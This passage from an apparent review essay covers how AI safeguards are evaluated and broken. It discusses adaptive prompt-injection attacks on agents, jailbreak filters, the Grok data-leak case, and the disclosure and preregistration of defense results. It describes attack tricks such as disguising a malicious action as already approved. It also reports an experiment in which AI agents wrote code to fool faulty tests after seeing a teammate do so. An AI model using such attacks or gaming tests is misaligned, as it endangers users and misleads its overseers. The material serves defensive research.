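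The effect on researchers is easier to document, and in two cases the negative result clearly changed what they did next. Narisetty and colleagues cite the paper on the twelve broken defenses as their reason for distrusting static tests of the newer designs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, cite the same paper to explain why their attacker knows which defense it faces.

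### A small test of Progent

Progent, the defense that largely held in the AutoDojo tests, uses ordinary software to check an agent's actions against a list of permitted ones. But a language model writes that list and can extend it as the agent learns more. Narisetty and colleagues aimed their adaptive attack at that model. They disguised the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already approved, hoping the model would add it to the list.

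The experiment used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent and was run three times on parts of AgentDojo. The figures below are average attack success rates.

| Simulated application | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
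| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey, so the drop from 4.2% to 2.6% doesn't mean that Progent works better against a clever attacker. Because they didn't run the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, readers can't tell how much of the low success rate is due to Progent. If the attack had succeeded only 5% of the time without a defense, Progent would have contributed very little.

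The results also differed between applications, which the averages don't show. In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded about twice as often as the standard one. The increase of 1.8 points is larger than the standard deviation of either figure (0.7 and 1.3), although Narisetty and colleagues dismiss it as within one standard deviation. With so few runs, the increase could still be due to chance. The workspace results are uninformative because the agent ignored the planted instructions even without a defense.

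Progent made the agent less useful and slower. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, but they acknowledge their test's limits and call it a preliminary data point. Their result agrees with the AutoDojo tests and with those of Progent's developers, whose adaptive attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 4.2% of the time. These three modest successes are encouraging, but the tests involved far less effort than went into breaking the twelve earlier defenses.

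### Do layers of filters fail together?

Companies often respond to a weak filter by adding another one. Whether this helps depends on how often both filters miss the same attack. If the first lets through a share *p*₁ of attacks and the second a share *p*₂, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each filter misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, ρ is 0 and only 1% of attacks get past both. If ρ is 0.5, the figure is 5.5%. If they always fail together, it is 10% and the second filter adds nothing.

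Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure whether seven safeguards against jailbreaks fail on the same requests. The safeguards included a separate guard model and two detectors that read the model's internal activity. They attacked each one separately on the old open model Vicuna-7B, using the same 100 harmful requests. Two safeguards might fail on the same requests because they share a weakness, or because the model answers those requests easily. To estimate the second effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice with no safeguard. The results of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a clearly higher one. The experiment therefore found no pair with a special shared weakness, but it also didn't support the hope that different-looking filters fail independently.

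The results for the complete stack are more useful to a company. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted its performance from separate measurements of its components, and the prediction was too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to tell. They also predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of the harmless requests in the test, but it refused 83%.

The guard model provided most of the protection. It reduced attack success from 74% to 3%, while another safeguard reduced it only to 65% and the other five had no measurable effect. But a different attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts, succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. A company that had tested the stack only against the first attack would have badly overestimated the guard model's protection.

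Luo and Han are more positive about layers. They tested 15 defenses against 19 published attacks and found that well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness. The two papers don't really conflict, because Luo and Han used existing jailbreaks with a fixed number of tries, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker optimized against the safeguards themselves. Nasr and colleagues also got past combined filters, and they too doubt that adding more filters solves the problem. So layers probably help against attackers who reuse known methods, provided that somebody tests the combination.

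### Can an agent train on too many attacks?

OpenAI's plan for Atlas relies partly on finding attacks automatically and training the model to resist them. In November 2026, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues) tested whether a larger collection of attacks produces a more robust model, using two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

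He and colleagues then trained copies of the model on each collection, using one of two methods. In reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward for completing the user's task without obeying the attacker. In imitation, it learned to copy what it would have done without the attack. They did the same with a second model, Llama-8B, and tried three new attacks on each trained agent. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

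| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

The agents trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, but three of the gaps are only one or two tasks. On Llama-8B the two collections were also almost the same size, 1,783 attacks and 1,671, so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of having more. The only larger gap, 11 to 19 in the first row, would arise by chance roughly one time in ten if the two agents were equally robust. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more attacks reliably make an agent stronger, though it doesn't establish that they make it weaker.

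The training also did not make the agents worse than they were before. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that He et al. chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against the untrained Qwen3-4B, so even 19 out of 40 is an improvement.

He and colleagues think the automated attackers kept rewording a few successful tricks, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task. Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had noticed that the attacker could satisfy such features by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of these variations may learn to resist one trick very well and remain vulnerable to others.

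To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic techniques. They then scored how well these techniques accounted for a new set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. As RL-Hammer's collection of attacks grew, its score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.2. PISmith's score also stopped improving early, and sometimes fell. These results support the explanation better than the hijacking figures do, although they depend on a language model's judgment and on one family of new attacks.

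Their own method, PIPETTE, gives the automated attacker an extra reward of

success × (1 − *E*),

where success is 1 or 0 and *E* is the share of the attack that known techniques explain. A successful attack earns the most when it uses an unfamiliar technique, and a failed one earns nothing however original it is. On Qwen3-4B the score for new attacks rose to about 0.6.

PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns, because an agent can become hard to hijack simply by giving up whenever a document looks suspicious. Imitation training produced some of the lowest hijacking figures in the table, but Llama-8B's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40% to about 16%. PIPETTE trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, and gives it feedback on individual words of its reasoning instead of one score for the whole task. With this training, Qwen3-4B's completion rate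 on ordinary tasks rose slightly, from 62% to 65%.

Static attacks almost never worked on the agents trained with PIPETTE. Attackers who could revise their attempts about 250 times hijacked between 0% and 10% of the 40 test tasks, depending on the model. These are good results, but they come from PIPETTE's own developers, who allowed fewer attempts than Nasr and colleagues, whose search had up to 800 tries per case. The developers, He and colleagues, plan to release their code when the paper is published, which would let other researchers try a longer attack.

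## When should a weakness in a deployed safeguard be made public?

Anyone who breaks a research defense on a small open model can usually publish the attack the same day without putting users at risk. If the safeguard is in a deployed product, publishing may help criminals before the company can respond, but staying silent leaves people relying on protection that doesn't work. Software companies and security researchers fought over this problem for years before agreeing on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes.

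### How software companies handle a reported flaw

CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates reports between companies and people who find flaws in their software, such as a researcher who notices that a payroll program lets employees open each other's payslips. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases.

1. **Discovery:** the researcher works out how to trigger the flaw.
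2. **Reporting:** the researcher describes it to the program's maker, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if necessary.
3. **Validation and prioritization:** the maker checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. **Remediation:** the maker writes and tests a patch, and the researcher confirms that it works.
5. **Public awareness:** the maker, the researcher or the coordinator publishes the flaw and the remedy.
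6. **Deployment:** companies that use the program install the patch.

People who find a flaw usually keep the details confidential for an agreed 90 days, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, because the flaw will become public whether or not the patch is ready. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up the release of patches.

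### Why AI models fit this process poorly

A patched payroll program blocks access to the payslip every time, but a jailbreak that worked on 30% of tries before an update might still work on 5% afterward. The finder can't easily tell 5% from zero, because an attack with a 5% success rate has about a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. A few failed tries therefore don't confirm a fix, and the finder and the company can disagree in good faith about whether the flaw still exists.

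Most companies run their models on their own servers, which makes deployment easier than with software that customers have to install. It also lets the company change the model without telling anyone. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a security researcher's blog post, describes a 2024 flaw that leaked users' chat messages. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, first said it couldn't reproduce the leak, although several people had. A few weeks later the original demonstration stopped working, and the researcher couldn't tell whether xAI had fixed the flaw or changed something unrelated. A variant still worked, but xAI saw no practical impact and closed the report.

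(When a company releases a model for download, it has the opposite problem. It can't update the copies that people already have.)

A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and the finder then has to notify each company separately. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. They found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. An earlier survey they cite, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), found that many AI vendors have no clearly defined reporting channel. Even if every affected company hears about a flaw, some will need longer than others to respond. Waiting for all of them delays publication until the slowest is ready, but publishing as soon as the fastest is ready exposes the other companies' users.

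### Eleven weeks with a leak in Grok

In June 2026 the security company Adversa AI reported another leak in Grok. If a user asked Grok to summarize a web page that an attacker had prepared, the attacker could receive the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and everything the user had typed in that conversation, without the user seeing a warning.

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) dates the first report to June 3, when the company wrote to xAI (now SpaceXAI) and to its bug bounty program, which rewards people who report flaws. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix and didn't answer further messages on August 4 and 10. The attack still worked on August 19, 11 weeks after the report. Adversa published its findings the next day but left out the working attack text. xAI doesn't seem to have announced a fix since.

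Nobody seems to have reported that criminals used the leak, so the harm done by the delay is unknown. But for 11 weeks users didn't know to take the simple precaution of keeping private matters out of any conversation in which Grok read web pages. xAI could have warned them or restricted Grok's browsing until it had a fix.

Adversa published 12 days before the usual 90-day disclosure period ended. That seems defensible, because xAI had given no sign that it would have a fix by then. But Adversa also had a commercial interest in publishing, since it sells a security product that it says stops this kind of attack against coding agents. Its article withheld the attack text but explained the technique in enough detail that the omission may not have slowed a skilled attacker much.

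The same technique worked as a jailbreak against Google's Gemini. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) also reported that Adversa didn't tell Google because Google's vulnerability reporting program excludes jailbreaks. The attack had become much less successful against Gemini by August, and Adversa couldn't tell why.

### What stops people from reporting jailbreaks

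Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe three obstacles to disclosing jailbreaks. Many companies have no official channel for reporting them, the existing programs demand too much secrecy, and companies grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished rules. Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. They would benefit from the changes they want, but they also have first-hand experience of the problem.

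In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests. The email included evidence that Grok had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

Google has argued that a disclosure program is the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that they could report a single bad response but not describe a jailbreak method. They also disagree that fixes must take long, since some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if fixes do take long, that doesn't justify making reporting hard, because a company that needs years to fix a problem should want to hear about it early.

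Companies also have reasons to play down the weaknesses reported to them. They like to advertise that a model withstood outside testing, so a top severity grade is embarrassing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits matters too, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this fear explains any particular company's silence, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the cause was instead an understaffed safety team.

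### Safe harbor for researchers

Researchers can have their accounts suspended before they have anything to report, because testing a safeguard usually requires asking for things that the company's terms of service forbid. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of some researchers doing work in the public interest.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it would promise to make reasonable efforts not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and to offer an appeal if it suspends one by mistake.

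A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits vouch for people who want access. Legal protection would depend on conduct, such as whether the person reported the flaw promptly and avoided harming anyone. The company could no longer be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Some tests would still be risky, because a company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, for instance over illegal images a model produces during a test.

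After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear. More than two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still thought people who test for jailbreaks might be unprotected, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their standard security programs.

### What bug bounties let finders publish

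The embedded evaluators described earlier have negotiated rights to publish, but most people who find a jailbreak must accept whatever terms a company offers. In April 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five dangerous questions about biology. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". OpenAI (2026) later doubled the reward and added GPT-5.6 to the program. The table compares these terms with those of other companies, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave described them in August 2026.

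| Program | Who can take part | What a finder may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology (GPT-5.5) | Accepted applicants | Nothing covered by the NDA, which includes findings |
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Accepted applicants | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks (Claude Fable 5) | Anyone | Findings, once the timing is coordinated; other affected companies can be told |
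| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | Jailbreaks are excluded | No terms, because the programs don't cover jailbreaks |

Anthropic's cyber program is close to coordinated disclosure, though it pays finders nothing, while its weapons program can require them to stay silent indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber program after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak. The greater danger of weapons information could also explain part of the difference. That danger would justify keeping the model's answers and any attack that still works secret, but it would hardly justify a ban on mentioning that someone found a jailbreak that Anthropic has since fixed.

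Finders may also be unable to warn a second company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether the NDAs allow this, so the most widely effective jailbreaks could be the hardest to report to everyone affected.

In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner agencies published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, guidance for software makers and online services in general. According to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, it advises them to avoid blanket NDAs, offer a safe harbor and state how long people who find flaws should wait before publishing. An NDA that covers every finding and has no end date is hard to reconcile with that advice.

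### Who should coordinate?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs should cover harmful outputs and complete attack prompts. They want people who find weaknesses to be free to describe their work in general terms once the weakness is fixed or a deadline passes, and to tell governments and other affected companies sooner. They also want companies to publish their grading rules, run their programs all year and share data on jailbreaks. Anthropic and several partners, including Google and Microsoft, have begun part of this by publishing a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

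One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. The clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak, notify all affected companies at once and set a deadline for fixing it. Companies would fund the rewards for reporting jailbreaks. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people reported for each model and how long the fixes took, which outsiders currently can't find out.

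Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a tool that lets someone who finds a flaw fill in one form and send the report to several companies, public databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC. Following a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, it accepts any kind of flaw, so the finder needn't first decide whether a jailbreak counts as a security problem. The team consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tool can't make a company respond, and the team hasn't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

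A government could put more pressure on companies than a nonprofit could, and would probably get their attention faster. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposes that the US government's AI standards center and the National Security Agency (NSA) take in jailbreak reports, test them on models across the industry and authorize publication. But the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it might want to keep a useful flaw secret. If a government body coordinates disclosure, a fixed deadline is at least as important as it is with a company.

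### The case for silence and the case for publication

The main argument for silence is that a published attack helps people who couldn't have found it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons. How much secrecy prevents depends on how hard the attack is to find. In work by one of the two authors, combining simple, publicly known techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of four leading models, so keeping one of those secret protects very little.

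Another argument against publishing is that later models may train on the published text, as mentioned earlier, and could pick up attack techniques as well as bad behavior. Fixing the safeguard doesn't remove this risk, because the text stays online. The risk is a reason to withhold transcripts and attack texts, or to keep them out of training data, but it hardly applies to a statement that a certain filter misses 90% of attacks.

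The argument for publication is that beliefs about a safeguard affect what users type, which filters companies buy, and what governments regulate. Publication also puts pressure on a company that ignores private reports. Without orderly publication, a weakness often becomes public anyway, because many finders who dislike NDAs post their jailbreaks on social media.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers already harm 10 users a day through a flaw the company can fix, and that publishing the full attack would raise this to 40 until the fix arrives. If the company would fix the flaw quietly in 60 days, attackers would harm 600 users if it stayed secret. Immediate publication might shorten the wait to 20 days, but attackers would harm 800 users in that time. If the company would otherwise ignore the flaw for 300 days, secrecy would leave 3,000 users harmed, and immediate publication would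 be far better. The finder seldom knows in advance how the company will respond. A private report with a deadline works reasonably well in both cases, and a finder who gets no answer can warn users before the deadline without describing the attack.

If nobody can fix a flaw, there is no patch to wait for, and the decision to publish depends on whether the people at risk can protect themselves. With the same numbers, publishing the full attack would permanently raise the number of users harmed from 10 a day to 40 if nobody took precautions, so it reduces harm only if more than three-quarters of users heed the warning and avoid the danger. A warning without the method might raise the number only to 12, in which case it reduces harm if more than one user in six acts on it. This favors disclosing the flaw, the attack's success rate and any precautions, while withholding the attack itself.

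Glaze is a harder case, because a warning helps artists with new work but not with pictures copyists have already saved. Publishing the weakness was probably still right, since several of the attacks used ordinary tools that copyists could have tried anyway.

The people a jailbreak puts at risk may never use the product, so warning its users does little. If a jailbreak gives real help with a biological weapon and the company can't block it, the case for keeping the method secret, possibly permanently, is very strong. The company should still tell governments and other developers that the weakness exists. It can also restrict or withdraw the model, even if it can't fix the flaw.

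If nobody uses a research defense, publishing an attack on it exposes no users, and other researchers may build on the broken method if the attack stays unpublished. The finder should publish the attack in full so that others can check it. It is still worth giving the defense's authors a few weeks' notice, because they may spot a mistake in the attack. One attack, for example, changed pixels by 20 times the permitted amount. An attack on a research defense may also work on products, so the finder should try it on a few deployed systems before publishing and report it first to any companies affected.

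## Would preregistration bring failed defenses to light?

Disclosure rules help when an outsider finds a weakness in a defense, but often no outsider is involved when the makers abandon it themselves. If the makers had announced their test before running it, others would at least know there was a result to ask for. Medicine already works this way. A 1997 US law required researchers to register clinical trials, a public registry opened in 2000, and by 2005 leading medical journals had made registration a condition of publication.

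### Preregistration and Registered Reports

In preregistration, researchers record their hypotheses, methods and criteria, usually in a public archive, before they know the results. They can still decide not to write a paper, and a journal can reject one because the result is dull.

A Registered Report closes both gaps by having the journal decide whether to publish a study before it is carried out. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes two stages. Researchers first submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers can ask for changes, and if they approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the study finds. The researchers then run the study and submit the results. Reviewers now check only that the researchers followed the plan and that the evidence supports the conclusions. Researchers can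 add unplanned analyses if they label them as such.

The promise matters because most null results in the TESS archive were never written up, often because the researchers assumed that no journal would want them. Preregistration alone doesn't change that assumption.

### What happened in psychology

Psychology journals began offering Registered Reports in 2013. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 of them with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

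If unpublished failures alone explained this gap and the true success rate were 44%, researchers would have to run about 218 studies to get 96 positive results. They would publish four of the 122 failures and leave the other 118 unpublished, more than one for every published paper.

But we can't attribute the whole gap to the format. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors who are sure of publication may test riskier hypotheses, and that the format may attract people who were already careful about reporting. The two groups of papers also differed in journal and topic. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 Registered Reports to two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. The Registered Reports still supported fewer of their hypotheses. So differences between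 journals and topics probably don't explain the gap, but riskier hypotheses or more careful authors still could.

The evidence for preregistration without a promise to publish is weaker. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) summarizes four comparisons from psychology. Three found fewer positive results among preregistered studies, but all three included Registered Reports. The fourth excluded them and found that about 68% of results were positive whether or not the studies were preregistered.

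Wiseman and Watt's own data come from parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. The field is a useful test case because if nobody has such abilities, practically every positive result is a mistake. Since 2012 it has had a registry that reviews plans for confirmatory studies, sends nearly all of them back for revision, and posts them where researchers can't alter or withdraw them once testing has begun. Registered studies supported 16 of 100 hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 (46.6%) in unregistered studies from the same journals. Researchers chose whether to register, so the groups may differ in other ways. Wiseman and Watt suspect that a registry reduces bias only when somebody examines the plans and the public can see them.

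The parapsychology registry also shows which results are missing. Of its 53 confirmatory studies, 15 had no posted results, including five that the researchers had discontinued and eight that were still outstanding.

Somebody still has to compare the registered plans with the papers. According to research that Wiseman and Watt cite, the main outcome in the published paper doesn't match the registered one in about a third of registered clinical trials.

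### Two workshops and three papers

Machine-learning researchers can fool themselves by, for example, making choices after seeing the data or accidentally reusing test data. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes adapting preregistration to deal with these problems. By then, the NeurIPS conference had hosted two workshops that tried something close to Registered Reports. The organizers, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, wanted to get more negative results published (*The pre-registration workshop*).

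Authors submitted a proposal of up to five pages, without results. If reviewers accepted it, the authors presented it at the workshop, ran the experiments and could then submit a full paper to a proceedings volume. A second review checked that they had made a good-faith attempt to carry out the proposal.

The first volume, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contains 23 papers. At least one is about adversarial examples, but most cover subjects such as video generation and object detection. For the second workshop, the organizers' website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals and a May 2022 deadline for results. Only three of the ten appear as papers in dblp's listing of the 2021 volume.

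The other seven teams may have published elsewhere, missed the deadline or failed the second review. Some may have lost interest, since a workshop paper does much less for a career than one at the main conference. Acceptance in advance didn't get most of these studies into the proceedings, but it did leave a public list of the seven that are missing. The organizers summarized positive and negative results from earlier papers in their opening talk at the 2021 workshop, but they don't seem to have published the figures, so it is hard to say whether the format brought out more failures than usual. dblp lists no volume in the series after 2021.

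The workshops do suggest that review in advance needn't be slow. In 2021 authors had a decision about five weeks after the submission deadline.

### Scher's registry and Navaie's rules

Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* outlines a registry for AI safety, linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. The registry would spare researchers duplicate work, and it might let automated researchers process thousands of small negative results that no person would have time to read.

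Scher then argues against the idea at greater length than for it. We learn almost nothing about a method from a failed project unless the people who tried it were competent, so someone has to review the work, and the best reviewers probably have more important things to do. Companies would keep some research out of the registry. A team might discover something dangerous after promising to publish, and its silence would then hint at the discovery. Many researchers would also need to join before the registry was much use to any of them. Scher concludes that it doesn't seem like a very good idea, and would rather see respected researchers speak up for negative results, or small grants for people who write them up.

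Publishing a failed defense could help attackers, but this risk seems manageable because a team can report the attack's success rate and withhold the attack itself. It is harder to rule out that the team implemented the defense badly, because only a detailed report can show whether the idea or the training was at fault.

Navaie proposes a code for safety and alignment research that would require authors to preregister their hypotheses and analysis plans and report all their results, including null ones. They could withhold hazardous material if they listed what they had withheld, gave reasons, explained who could get access and said when they would reconsider. Conferences and funders could score papers against the code, as Navaie did with eight influential ones. For full marks on reporting, authors must include their failures and have chosen the main outcomes in advance. The second condition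 matters more because scorers rely on what they can verify from the paper and the material linked to it. They can't see a failure that the authors left out, but they can notice that a registered outcome is missing.

### Seventeen registered experiments on cheating agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) shows that preregistration can work in AI research even when each experiment depends on the one before. Vaid ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 AI agents. Agents were given programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only code written to fool the test could pass, and the instructions forbade such code. When agents saw in a shared record that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

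Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the design, the number of agents, the main outcome and the analysis code, and predicted a range for each result. Vaid dated and explained any later changes. Vaid also learned from earlier experiments, for example by using their cheating rates to decide how many agents a later one needed.

Some of the experiments tested defenses, and not all of the defenses worked. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated anyway. When an honest agent left a note in the record explaining why it had given up, 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. A warning in the team chat, however, cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Someone who wanted to publish a new defense could have written about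 the chat warning and never mentioned the note.

Vaid kept the protocols in the project's own repository and plans to release them with the published article. Until then, readers can't compare them with the results or tell whether there was an eighteenth experiment. Posting each protocol in a public registry would have taken little extra work.

### Registering an attack that doesn't exist yet

Researchers can name the drug when they preregister a drug trial, but nobody can describe an adaptive attack before the attacker has studied the defense. A plan that listed the attacks in advance would preregister only a static evaluation.

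A team can't specify its final attack at the start, but it can preregister how it will search for one. The plan can set out who will attack, what they will know, what budget they will have and when they will stop. Once the search is over, the attackers freeze their best attack and take the final measurement on test cases they haven't seen. The fresh cases are necessary because the best of several thousand attempts usually owes its success partly to luck.

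The stopping rule should treat the registered attack budget as a minimum. Carlini and Wagner broke one detector only with their second attack designed for it, so a plan that allowed a single attempt would have made the wrong conclusion look more credible. An attacker who has a better idea the following week should try it, and the report can mark the result as unplanned. That label hardly weakens a successful attack, because anyone can rerun it, whereas a claim that no attack worked depends on knowing how hard people tried.

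### A registration for an email filter

Here is how an invented team might register a test of a filter that protects an email assistant from prompt injection.

| Item | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Version | A digital fingerprint of the filter, plus the assistant's model and settings |
| Claim | Fewer than 1% of attempts get the assistant to send a private file to a stranger |
| Threat model | The attacker can email the user anything, knows how the filter works and can query a copy of the system, but can't change the user's request or the assistant's instructions |
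| Budget | Three attackers from outside the team, each with at least 40 hours and 5,000 queries |
| Control | The same attackers also attack the assistant without the filter |
| Stopping rule | The search ends when all three have used their budgets. They freeze the best attack, a program that writes a new email for each task, and run it on 300 new tasks drawn at random |
| Success | The file reaches the stranger's address, according to the mail server's log |
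| Publication | The team posts the result within 90 days of the last trial, whatever it is, but withholds the attack while it works on any product |

Several of these lines would have prevented problems in earlier cases. A fingerprint of the code would have kept Sabre from answering a successful attack with a different version. The control guards against weak attackers. If they can't break the unprotected assistant either, their failure against the filter isn't evidence that the filter works. The optimizer in *RAISED* had this problem. The mail server's log makes an automated judge unnecessary.

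The team should also say in advance how it will interpret the score. Zero successes in 300 trials would support the claim. Seven or more would refute it, because an attack with a true success rate of 1% would succeed that often only about 3% of the time. The team would have to report anything from one to six as inconclusive.

### What 300 failed attacks show

If every trial succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no successes in 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

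(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If the true rate were higher than 0.99%, a run of 300 failures would happen less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound. The team needs at least 299 trials to get a bound below 1%.

That is less reassuring than it looks, because by the same equation an attacker who succeeds 0.99% of the time has a 95% chance of getting through at least once in 300 emails.

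The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the frozen attack consisted of only ten texts, each tried on 30 tasks, and each text either always worked or never did. The team would then have ten independent trials instead of 300, and the upper bound would be 26%.

Most importantly, as with the output filter in the first section, the bound covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those tested, which here means emails written by one program for one kind of task. The queries from the search phase don't extend it to other attacks, because the attackers chose each query based on the last one. The 15,000 failed queries show that three people made a serious effort, but they don't give the probability that a fourth would fail. Navaie accepts the same limit for tests of general-purpose AI systems, whose possible inputs are practically endless.

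### Which failures would stay hidden

People can cheat a registry by running a test first and registering it only after they see a good result. This is easy when the test takes an afternoon of computing. Outside attackers make cheating harder, because the team can't know in advance what they will find.

Teams also won't register every idea. A team will probably try a defense against some known attacks first and register it only if it passes. In the invented example from the first section, 36.5 of 100 defenses failed the static test, and these would go unpublished. The other 63.5 would go on to a registered adaptive test. If that test had the error rates assumed in the example, and its errors were unrelated to those of the static test, about 12 would pass and 52 would fail.

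So the registry would bring 52 failures to light and miss 36.5. Other teams would still waste some work because of the ones it missed. But nearly all of the 52 are defenses that don't work, and their makers would have published them as successes without the second test.

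## Does requiring adaptive attacks make published results reliable?

A preregistered test is unreliable if its attack is weak, so many researchers want every defense paper to include an attack designed for that defense. By 2020, most papers on image defenses did. One team then checked thirteen such papers and found that every defense was weaker than reported, usually because the paper's own attack was poor.

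### The guidance from 2019

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advised researchers who build an image defense to then try as hard as they can to break it. Researchers should ask why existing attacks might fail against the defense and change the attacks accordingly, because other people tuned those attacks to older defenses. Carlini and colleagues called stopping an attacker who doesn't know about the defense only "an absolute bare-minimum".

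Random testing can't replace an attack, because an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that make the system fail. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random inputs have less than a 0.1% chance of including a failure.

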